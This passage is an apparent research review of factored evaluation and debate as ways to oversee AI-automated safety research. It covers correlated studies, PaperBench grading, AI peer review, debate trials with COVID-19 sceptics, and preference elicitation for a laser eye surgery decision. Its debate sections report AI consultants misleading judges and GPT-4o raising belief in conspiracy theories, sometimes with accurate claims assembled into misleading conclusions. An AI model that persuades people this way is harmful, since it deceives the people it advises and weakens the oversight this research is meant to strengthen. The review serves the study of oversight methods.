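The second row is the most worrying for factored evaluation. A judge who sees one study and knows about the doubtful assumption would correctly say that an unsafe system has a 44% chance of producing a favourable result, instead of 40%. But if ten judges each make this correction and a program multiplies their answers, the resulting probability of ten favourable results is still far too low, because no judge can see that the other nine studies depend on the same assumption.

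Ten more studies of the same kind barely change the risk, while one study that avoids the assumption nearly halves it. A well-designed tree would therefore include a separate subquestion about whether the assumption is true. The judge could then combine the studies once as if it were true and once as if it were false.

This works only for connections that somebody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues expect many to be unknown, particularly when the AI agents doing the research share the same training. Checking the studies in pairs can also miss connections, because three results can be connected even if any two of them are independent. For example, when someone tosses two fair coins, three facts are how the first lands, how the second lands and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help to predict either of the others, but any two determine the third.

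An agent could select a few key papers to reduce the number of connections to consider, but then the assessment depends on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a tool from safety engineering, to map how uncertainties depend on each other. They also propose having an agent carry out a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and its score would measure how much information the new studies preserve. But an agent could also predict the conclusions of misleading papers, so a good score wouldn't show that the conclusions were true.

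Prover-estimator debate partly addresses the problem, since it requires the estimator to say how the subclaims depend on each other. But in practice the estimator would still have to discover the shared assumption.

### Grading replications with a tree of criteria

Judging research in parts is easier when the parts are nearly clear-cut. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested how well AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The agents had to write all the code from scratch and reproduce each paper's results. To grade the attempts, the researchers worked with an author of each paper to write a tree of requirements, which they split until they estimated that an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes.

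The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, ranging from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another. The judge passes or fails each one by checking whether the code correctly implements a method, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. Each score higher in the tree is a weighted average of the scores directly below it, as in the rubric for agents that break into computer networks.

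The judge was a language model that graded one requirement at a time, using the paper and the most relevant files. On partial replications of five papers, the judge using OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 of 0.83 against human grades, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Grading cost about $66 per paper with this judge. Starace and colleagues estimated that an expert would need 12 hours, which would cost $1,200 at $100 an hour.

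These results are encouraging for small, well-defined questions, but experts had already made the fuzzy judgements about which outcomes mattered and how much. Each tree took several weeks to write, and Starace and colleagues acknowledged that different trees could have been equally valid. They also found that language models at the time struggled to write reliable trees on their own. A successful replication also establishes less than a safety assessment does, because it shows that the code produces the reported numbers, but those numbers may not support the paper's conclusion.

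The trees also don't record exactly which requirements depend on which others, something Starace and colleagues suggested adding. These dependencies matter because code can satisfy many separate requirements and still fail to produce the paper's results. On a cheaper version of the test, which grades only whether the code looks correct without running it, the model o1's scores correlated only weakly (0.48) with its scores on the full test.

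### Finding flaws and deciding how much they matter

Reviewing a paper for flaws is closer to the safety question, and people are not very good at it. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes controlled trials in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped only a little.

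AI systems may now find more. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so these figures don't show how many sound passages the systems also criticised. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. When judges accepted false claims about Ebert's reviews, they too had most often overlooked missing evidence.

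Combining reviewers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine model judges whose errors coincided so often that it was worth about two independent votes. A standard formula shows what this implies for larger panels. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

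independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that level even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.3. Ought's idea of letting several people vote on each step would therefore achieve much less with a panel of similar models.

AI reviewers can still make correct criticisms that human reviewers miss. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, one criticism at a time. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers made, they judged 81.8% correct. But pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers.

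Models have more trouble judging whether an experiment could support its conclusion at all. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested models on pairs of experimental designs, where one design in each pair contained a single planted flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the designs affected their choices. They also favoured designs that were specific, transparent about procedure or conventional, even when the flaw lay in those features. Real research should be harder to judge, because it can have several interacting flaws and there is no flawless version to compare it with.

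Finding a paper's flaws isn't enough to tell whether its conclusion still holds, because someone also has to decide how serious the flaws are. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where a system reviewed papers in several stages. The system caught more planted errors than the underlying model did alone, and people at the conference preferred its reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. However, it had difficulty judging which problems mattered most.

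### Tests with people who are not experts

Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether splitting helps. Researchers would choose questions that are easy for an expert in a field but hard for an outsider, give outsiders different kinds of AI assistance, and check their answers against the experts'. They also propose having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while a second team uses other agents to try to find them.

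No published experiment from 2026 seems to have tested non-experts in this way. The closest is a planned trial in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), with 50 students from a single laboratory. Each student will first complete a review alone, then either receive AI feedback or continue unaided for the same amount of time. The trial will measure whether the feedback helps students find major problems without leading them to raise false ones. It is relevant to factored evaluation because it organises the reviews by individual concerns, but the students will not be complete outsiders and each will still review the whole paper.

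*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) studied a task closer to a safety assessment, in which climate scientists used an AI assistant to assess a body of research. Most of them considered the resulting report a solid foundation that needed only minor polishing, but 69% said they trusted the assistant only partially and 31% not at all. One reported weakness was trouble combining numerical ranges from several sources, a simple form of the recombination problem. The scientists wrote most of the final report themselves, so the study is weak evidence of how people without their knowledge would have done.

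A test with outsiders needs questions on which experts agree, because otherwise there is no ground truth. Even if the test succeeds, a method that brings outsiders up to the experts' level might simply reproduce the experts' shared mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest taking questions from completed research that the AI model has not seen, which avoids part of this problem because later results show who was right.

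Practical experience is also limited. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising more capable systems, in production. The critics that helped train DeepSeekMath-V2 may come close, but they check mathematical proofs, whose correctness is much more clear-cut than that of safety assessments.

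### Which research is easier to evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic, because he thinks much of the research on AI safety is of a kind that people evaluate well. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement has improved. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they also have to interpret results, but they can test their interpretations with new experiments or check the mathematics. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue about the work before they have to decide. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

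He classes a large share of alignment research as normal science. Researchers can experiment on AI models quickly and examine their internal workings, which gives them better access to their subject than neuroscientists have to the brain. Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating open-ended work in areas such as medicine or business strategy.

Some evidence already supports this optimism. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce alignment failures such as deception in a language model. The best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. However, the agents were improving scores on safety benchmarks, so this is number-go-up work. Someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, although the best method also did well in a separate audit of the model's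 behaviour.

Carlsmith agrees that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because it has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. He also doubts that splitting a task into small pieces can make up for every gap in knowledge. He thinks a huge team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new string theory paper, even if the task were split this way and AI systems debated the relevant points.

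Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will first automate the research that people can check, and then use that research to improve methods for evaluating the rest. For example, they could run many experiments in which physicists from other fields try to reproduce recent results in string theory with the help of an AI that has never seen those results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them. The AI's research would only have to match that of the best human experts, and Carlsmith thinks people could evaluate work at that level much more easily than superhuman work.

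A reader who replied to *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong objected that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. The reader had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical messengers and found very different numbers. More data alone may not resolve such a conflict, because someone has to work out whether the experiments measured the same thing. If so, even the research that Carlsmith considers easiest to check contains some fuzzy subquestions, though biologists can often test their answers with another experiment.

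## Disputed public claims and moral questions

People can resolve some public disputes by experiment, as biologists can when they disagree about a measurement. For example, whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones is a factual question, even if people who feel strongly about masks find the answer hard to accept. Whether a government should require masks also depends on how much freedom is worth giving up for safety, which no experiment can settle.

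People often argue about factual claims and moral questions together, but a test of factored evaluation has to separate them. Experimenters can compare verdicts on factual claims with the evidence and see whether strong prior beliefs get in the way, but they have no answer key for moral questions. The evidence on factual claims is again indirect, because it comes from debate rather than factored evaluation.

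### A test with COVID-19 sceptics

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The participants judged 121 claims that scientific articles had confirmed or refuted, such as the claim that infected pregnant women have a higher risk of severe illness.

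Each participant first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued over three rounds, one for the claim and one against, and the participant could question them before answering again. The models could cite web pages, including some that contained misinformation, but the participant could not read the pages. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Each condition had 448 sessions.

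| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven percentage points from debate. The paper's abstract gives improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare debate with consultancy. Debate's lead over consultancy was large for mainstream judges mainly because consultants had made them worse, and for sceptics it was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

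The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as everyone else. People's general view of the pandemic doesn't determine their answer to each specific question. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that cloth masks are inferior. The experiment therefore provides less evidence than it might seem to about people whose beliefs lead them to the wrong answer.

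Having an opponent did help judges keep correct answers. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, the judge gave it up about half the time. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of all their consultancies but only 8.6% of their debates.

However, the debates came after the consultancies, and Rahman and colleagues invited back only 51 of the participants, chosen for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. Even these judges were overconfident. Their Brier score, which uses the same squared penalty as Guan and Hou's training, was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, the latter only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

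The study also included 184 claims about climate, but only language models judged them. Their accuracy fell sharply when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, but was steadier with debate. It is still unknown whether debate would help people with strong views on climate change.

Models are a doubtful substitute for such people. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. With debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time and their human counterparts 70.1%, but they agreed on only 66.1% of verdicts. They would have agreed on about 61% even if their errors were unrelated, so the imitation seems to have captured little of how these people judged.

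### People whose beliefs point the wrong way

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests mistaken beliefs more directly. It used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and participants stated a general belief before answering the specific question. For example, someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also reject the true statement that a US ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s constrained an existing market.

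Participants with a false general belief answered the specific question correctly 20.0% of the time before a debate and 44.4% afterwards, while those with a correct belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the combined rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was (p = 0.028). People with mistaken beliefs seem to have gained at least as much as the others, but they still scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The combined 57.6%, from 92 people, is not clearly better than guessing either.

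A single consultant produced no gain (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Few people have much to lose by admitting a mistake about topics like supersonic aircraft, but someone whose friends all distrust vaccines may lose a lot by changing their mind. Michael and colleagues warned that their positive results might not hold for political, ethical or ideologically charged questions.

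### False conclusions from true claims

Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth when only one side is argued, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

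These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level, so an opponent would probably help. But the correction had two advantages that a debater lacks: it came last, and the researchers had told participants that the first model had misled them.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information reduced how much its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The increase shrank partly because the model sometimes refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. True claims could also mislead, as belief still rose by 5.1 points under this instruction in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, and by more than 10 points in the same quarter of the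 two earlier experiments.

A judge who checked those claims one at a time would approve most of them. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. To catch the difference, factored evaluation needs a question about what the claims show together, like the one Barnes and Christiano added to each round of debate.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a misleading impression of something else. For example, a judge might correctly accept that cloth masks filter less than surgical ones but come away thinking that cloth masks are useless. This could happen even if each judge sees only one step, because the wording of that step could mislead.

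### What a person would conclude after reflection

The first difficulty with moral questions is defining a right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) suggested using the answer a person would give after overcoming their biases, learning everything relevant and thinking for as long as they needed. The paper called this "reflective equilibrium", a term from philosophy.

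Nobody can observe that answer directly. To get closer to it, Irving and Askell proposed asking about reasons as well as preferences. The question "Do you prefer A or B?" becomes "Do you prefer A or B in light of this argument?" Debate is one way to find arguments worth considering.

Arguments can also make a judge worse. A biased judge who is willing to change may become fairer once somebody points out the bias, but one who likes hearing the bias confirmed will reward experts for confirming it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, though they called this just an intuition.

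They wanted to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and then move gradually towards questions about values. An intermediate step is to study biases, where experimenters need to know only part of the answer. In an earlier experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés with names that sounded either white or African American, and the name significantly changed the chance of a response. Nobody can say for certain which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not affect the decision.

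Irving and Askell suggested adding a few steps of debate to such decisions. For otherwise identical résumés, the bias to measure would be

|P(call back | first name) − P(call back | second name)|.

Suppose judges call back 30% of applicants with one name and 20% with the other, and debate changes these figures to 26% and 25%. Reducing the gap from ten points to one would be progress, but it wouldn't show that the decisions are good, because a judge who rejected everybody would have no gap.

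Irving and Askell cautioned that reflective equilibrium might not work when applied to actual people, whose moral judgements involve emotion and intuition as well as reasoning. They also expected some disagreements to remain after any amount of reflection. In those cases an AI system could choose an action that is reasonable on either view, ask people to deliberate further, or do nothing. They admitted that doing nothing may not be the best choice, since in an epidemic, for instance, people may die while everyone deliberates.

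### Dividing a moral dilemma

Suppose a city has enough vaccine for only one group. Plan A gives it to people over 75. Plan B gives it to shop workers, who kept working throughout the epidemic. A judge could divide the choice like this, with invented numbers:

1. **Facts.** Plan A would prevent 10 deaths, and those people would live another 8 years on average, or 80 years in total. Plan B would prevent 4 deaths, with 35 further years each, or 140 in total. Judges can check such estimates against medical data.
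2. **Principles.** Should the city save as many lives as possible, or as many years of life? Does it also owe something to people who took risks for others?
3. **Application.** If the city does owe them something, does that include shop workers who had no real choice about working?
4. **Weighing.** Leaving that debt aside, let each life saved count as 1 and each year of life as v. Plan A scores 10 + 80v and Plan B scores 4 + 140v, so Plan A is better if v is below 0.1.

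Plan A saves six more lives and Plan B saves 60 more years of life. Someone who sets v at 0.05 will choose Plan A, and someone who sets it at 0.2 will choose Plan B, even if they agree on every fact.

#### Where the value judgement can hide

One objection is that the person who writes the subquestions can settle the dilemma without appearing to. If the factual part asks only which plan saves more lives, the choice of question decides the dilemma in favor of Plan A. A judge asked which plan has the greater health benefit must decide whether to count lives or years, even though the question sounds neutral. Irving and Askell themselves doubted that anyone can cleanly separate facts from values. The same problem arises in the final weighing if the designer of the recombination rule picks v.

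The reply is that a holistic judgement also involves all these choices but leaves them unstated. When v, the value of a year of life, is written down, two people can discover that they disagree about that value and not about death rates.

Some evidence suggests that locating a disagreement helps with factual questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) reports experiments in which models worked together to find where they disagreed, examined the evidence, and either reached agreement or isolated the point on which the dispute depended. Non-expert models that judged the results were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for ordinary debate. For a moral question, finding that point would clarify the disagreement but wouldn't show who is right.

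The reply is persuasive as long as somebody can challenge the subquestions. In factored evaluation, an expert defending Plan B could object that the tree leaves out what the city owes the workers. But neither expert has a reason to mention prisoners, who might have a stronger claim than either group, so their omission could easily go unchallenged.

#### Different judges for different steps

Sending each step to a new judge creates another problem, because people often revise a principle when they see where it leads. Someone might accept that the city should save the most years of life, then reject this on realising that it puts a healthy 30-year-old ahead of a 50-year-old in greater danger. A judge who sees only the principle doesn't see cases like this, and the judge who applies it has to take it as given.

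The judges' separate answers can also combine into a verdict that most of them reject. Suppose the workers go first only if the city owes priority to people who took risks and shop workers qualify as such people. Three judges answer as follows:

| | Does the city owe priority? | Do shop workers qualify? | Should they go first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
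| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on each step, both steps pass and the workers go first. If they vote on the conclusion, the workers lose two to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It can also arise with factual questions, but in those cases people eventually find out which vote was wrong. For a moral question like this one, the choice between the two procedures is itself partly a question of values.

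### Why agreement is not enough

Even a large majority can be wrong. If 101 independent judges are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. The vote splits about 55 to 46 in both cases, so only an independent standard could show which side is correct. Moral questions don't have a standard that everybody accepts. Experiments helped to end the belief in the aether, but there may never be a similar test for a moral mistake that most people share.

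Discussion can also create agreement without improving judgement. In an experiment from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after reading a factual debate. The researchers told some copies to start from a true general belief and others from a false one. Copies in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority, and the group's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. With a moral question, the researchers would have seen the consensus but not the loss of accuracy.

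### What a test could measure instead

The same paper left out questions without ground truth because a change in a judge's beliefs would not show that their judgement had improved. It describes plans for a separate study of such questions and mentions bias and fairness as possible measures.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, including moral ones, and examined the debaters' prior beliefs. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. That could give sincere experts an advantage even when nobody knows the answer, though sincere experts can still have bad values.

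A test of factored evaluation could look at three properties of the verdicts themselves.

Experimenters could test whether a verdict is stable by asking the same person again a month later, reversing the order of the arguments, or having two teams divide the dilemma independently. If one team's subquestions lead a judge to Plan A and the other's lead the same judge to Plan B, the verdict depends on how the dilemma was divided. Stability is only a minimum requirement, since a stubborn or prejudiced judge may give the same verdict every time.

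The résumé test is one way to check whether a judge is consistent. Another is to swap details that the judge considers irrelevant, such as the name of the city, and see whether the judgment changes. A third is to check whether someone who sets v at 0.05 for vaccines uses a similar value for ambulances. An inconsistency may be a mistake, or the tree may have left out a relevant difference.

To test for endorsement on reflection, the judge could read the completed tree and the strongest objections to it, then say whether they still accept the verdict and how the parts led to it. This test comes closest to Irving and Askell's standard, but persuasion can distort the result. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than those against, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments for. Approval right after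 a one-sided conversation is therefore weak evidence. Approval would be stronger evidence if the judge had also heard the best case for the other side and still approved some weeks later.

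## Personal decisions such as laser eye surgery

Personal decisions are easier than moral questions in one way, because only one person's preferences have to count. Someone choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses doesn't need other people to agree about how much convenience matters. But no document contains that person's preferences, and the person may not know them until somebody asks.

Ought's public record contains no test of factored evaluation on laser eye surgery or any other personal decision. The evidence therefore comes from psychology experiments on how people choose, trials of aids for medical decisions, and a large study of advice from a language model. None of these studies had rival experts, or judges who saw only one step, so they can show whether parts of the process are likely to work, but not whether the whole process does.

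### From two answers to a few factors

Ought began its example with answers from two experts. One advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits. The other recommends it because it will pay for itself within ten years in avoided costs and saved time. The judge can't tell which answer is better, and so asks three subquestions:

1. Which factors should the person consider?
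2. How do surgery and glasses compare on those factors?
3. Given the comparison, what should the person do?

Even the first question is too hard to judge directly, because a list of factors that starts with appearance and one that starts with fraud may both sound reasonable. The judge therefore asks which factors people discuss in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, and which appear in the most recent clinical trial. Anyone can read the posts and see whether "appearance, cost, risk of complications" describes them better than "fraud, cancer risk". These answers help the judge choose between the longer lists.

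This procedure rewards experts for describing the posts faithfully, but the posts may not be a good guide. People with bad experiences may be more likely to write about them, and ten strangers may not mention something that matters a lot to this person, such as having to drive at night.

The second subquestion mixes facts that a stranger can check with facts that only the person knows. It could split like this:

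| Subquestion | Who can settle it |
|---|---|
| What does the most recent trial report about complications? | Anyone who reads the trial |
| Is this person a suitable patient? | A specialist who examines their eyes |
| What would glasses cost over the next ten years? | Anyone, once the person has said what they usually buy |
| How much does the person mind wearing glasses? | Only the person |
| What risk would the person accept to be rid of glasses? | Only the person |

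*Refractive Eye Surgery* (Wilkinson, Cozine and Khan, 2017), a review for family doctors, reports general agreement that more than 90% of appropriately selected patients get good results. It also notes that there are few high-quality studies of long-term outcomes and complications. A judge who knows nothing about eyes can verify both statements. But the 90% figure applies only to suitable patients, and splitting a question into parts can easily lose that condition. And with so few long-term studies, careful reading may not settle what the risk is after twenty years.

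Whether laser eye surgery pays for itself depends on the person. Suppose surgery costs $4,000 (an invented figure). It pays for itself within ten years for someone who would otherwise spend more than $400 a year on glasses and contact lenses. For someone who buys a $200 pair of glasses every two years, it takes 40 years. The expert also counted saved time. Five minutes a day adds up to about 300 hours over ten years, which is worth $3,000 to someone who values an hour at $10 and nothing to someone who doesn't mind cleaning glasses.

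The root question may also leave out the best option. The McMaster Optimal Aging Portal describes a guide for people considering LASIK, the most common kind of laser eye surgery. The guide covers several alternatives, including other laser procedures and implantable lenses. If one expert has to defend surgery and the other has to defend glasses, they may have little reason to mention these alternatives.

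In its example, Ought doesn't explain how a judge would settle the third subquestion, which is the hardest. To settle it, someone has to find out what the person wants and combine that with the facts.

### Asking the person

In his 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller listed interactive question-answering as one way to make Ought's experiments more subjective. The judge or an AI system asks the person about their preferences and treats the replies as evidence. If one expert claims that the person would happily wear glasses for life, the other can point to a reply where they said the opposite. The replies would play the same role as quotations from a film review, but unlike a review, their wording can depend on who is asking.

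Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could ask the questions. Their method, called GATE (generative active task elicitation), had three stages:

1. GPT-4 questioned a person for five minutes. Depending on the version, it asked about invented examples, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones.
2. GPT-4 then used the conversation to predict how likely the person was to say yes in a set of new cases.
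3. The person judged the same cases. The score was the average probability that GPT-4 had given to the person's actual answers, compared with its predictions before any conversation.

The 388 participants answered questions about which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. People differed enough for the questions to be useful. The average uncertainty about an answer was 0.77 bits, the same as when people split about 77 to 23 on a question.

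GATE usually did better than having people write a paragraph about their preferences. It improved the final predictions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and did better in 7 of 10 on a measure that also took speed of learning into account. Yes-or-no questions beat the written paragraphs on all three topics, although the result for the moral question was not statistically significant. People found answering the model's questions no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

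A single written statement can be unreliable. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". A judge who had only the written statement would have had good evidence for rejecting that address, but the participant would have disagreed. On this topic, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, though that could be chance.

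Li and colleagues also checked whether the questioning had changed people's preferences. Participants who had talked to the model judged the new cases much as the others did, which is reassuring for short conversations about articles and email addresses. But the people in this study could recognise what they wanted when they saw it. Someone who has never had eye surgery can't judge life without glasses in the same way, so there are no equivalent cases to test a prediction against.

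A newer study gives some reason to trust what people say about their own priorities. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose 100 times between two rental homes or two films. The options varied on nine attributes, such as size and traffic for the homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices.

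The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. About half the participants in the home experiments had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them still left correlations of 0.75 and 0.82. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices and were paid for accuracy. This supports asking the person directly rather than having an expert infer their priorities from past behaviour.

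However, Morris and colleagues measured whether people knew how they had chosen and didn't assess whether the choices were good. The participants had also just made 100 similar choices, with the attributes of each option listed for them. Most people decide whether to have eye surgery only once, and they may have no settled priorities to report.

### Adding up the factors

Decision analysis, the formal study of how to make decisions, offers a simple rule for recombination. Each option gets a score v from 0 to 1 on every factor, each factor gets a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The total is

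w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

the same kind of weighted sum that rubrics use. Here the weights belong to the person who has to live with the decision, so there is no question of whose weights to use.

Suppose someone gives cost a weight of 0.2, convenience 0.5 and safety 0.3:

| Factor | Weight | Surgery | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Convenience | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
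| Total | | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Surgery scores higher by a clear margin. The rule suits factored evaluation because one judge can score safety without knowing the cost, and a program can add up the scores.

The rule works only if the value of doing well on one factor doesn't depend on how the option does on the others. Suppose the person is a pilot whose career would end if surgery caused a complication. Surgery's safety score falls to 0, the lowest possible, and its total to 0.12 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.57, which is still higher than the 0.52 for glasses. Under the rule, the pilot should risk their career because surgery is convenient, even though every separate score may be right.

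One could reply that the pilot's weights are wrong, and that safety should count for more because a complication would now be much worse. If cost and convenience keep the same ratio to each other, glasses score higher once the weight of safety exceeds about 0.34. Changing the weights fixes this example, but only if whoever sets them knows about the job. A judge who asks "How much do you care about safety?" may get the same answer from a pilot as from anyone else.

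Changing the weights can't fully solve the problem, because the right weights depend on whether the complication happens. A pilot who can no longer fly loses their salary, so money matters more to them than before. If part of the surgery's convenience was not needing glasses in the cockpit, that benefit is gone.

An alternative is to score whole outcomes instead of factors. Let keeping glasses count as 0, successful surgery as 1, and a serious complication as −L. If a complication has probability p, surgery is better on average when

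(1 − p) > p × L,

so when L is less than (1 − p)/p. With a risk of 1%, the limit is 99. Someone who thinks a complication would be 20 times as bad as success would be good should have the surgery, and a pilot who puts it at 300 should not. If the true risk is only 0.2%, the limit rises to 499 and even the pilot should go ahead.

This divides the question neatly, since medical research can estimate p and only the person can supply L. The calculation also allows for the connections between income, convenience and safety, because the person considers the ruined career as a whole. But setting L is then a difficult holistic judgement. Few people could confidently say whether losing their career would be 50 or 500 times as bad as giving up glasses would be good, and at a risk of 1%, surgery is worthwhile if the answer is 50 but not if it is 500.

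The judge could at least check whether the factors depend on each other before adding them up, for example by asking whether any single outcome would make the other factors irrelevant. In factored evaluation, the expert who defends glasses has a reason to ask this and find out that the person flies planes.

People often don't use the additive rule themselves. It best described only 40% of the participants in Morris and colleagues' experiments, while the rest simplified the choice, for instance by looking only at the most important attribute. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an article in The MIT Press Reader, describes experiments in which most people chose the option that a sum of their own importance ratings predicted. The two findings are compatible, because a shortcut often picks the same option as the full sum. The sum is more likely to pick the wrong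 option for someone with one overriding concern, like the pilot.

### When giving reasons changes the choice

Factored evaluation needs reasons that people can put into words, because each reason has to become a question or an answer. Some well-known experiments suggest that asking people to give reasons for their personal choices can make those choices worse.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated choice. The ratings of the students who gave reasons had a correlation of only 0.11 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

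In a second experiment, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Again, those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion. Other students evaluated every attribute of every course, which is closer to factored evaluation. *Thinking Too Much* reports that evaluating many attributes can moderate people's judgements, so they distinguish less between the options. Someone who strongly prefers glasses to surgery might therefore look almost indifferent after scoring both on a dozen factors.

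Wilson later conceded that agreement with experts is a strange standard for a matter of taste, and used people's own satisfaction instead. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 students five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Everyone then rated the posters and privately chose one to take home.

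Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. The two groups liked their chosen posters equally at the time. When an experimenter phoned about three and a half weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied than the others on a combined measure that included whether they had hung the poster up and how much money they would want for it.

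Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that people don't always know why they like something, so they give whatever reasons are easy to describe. Someone who likes a Monet may find it easier to say that haystacks are dull than to say why they like the painting. The stated reasons change their preference for a while, but the old feeling comes back.

The same thing could happen in a tree of subquestions about eye surgery. A vague dislike of having a laser near one's eyes is harder to describe than cost or recovery time, so it may never become a subquestion. It would then have no effect on the final answer, and the person might not notice it again until the day of the operation.

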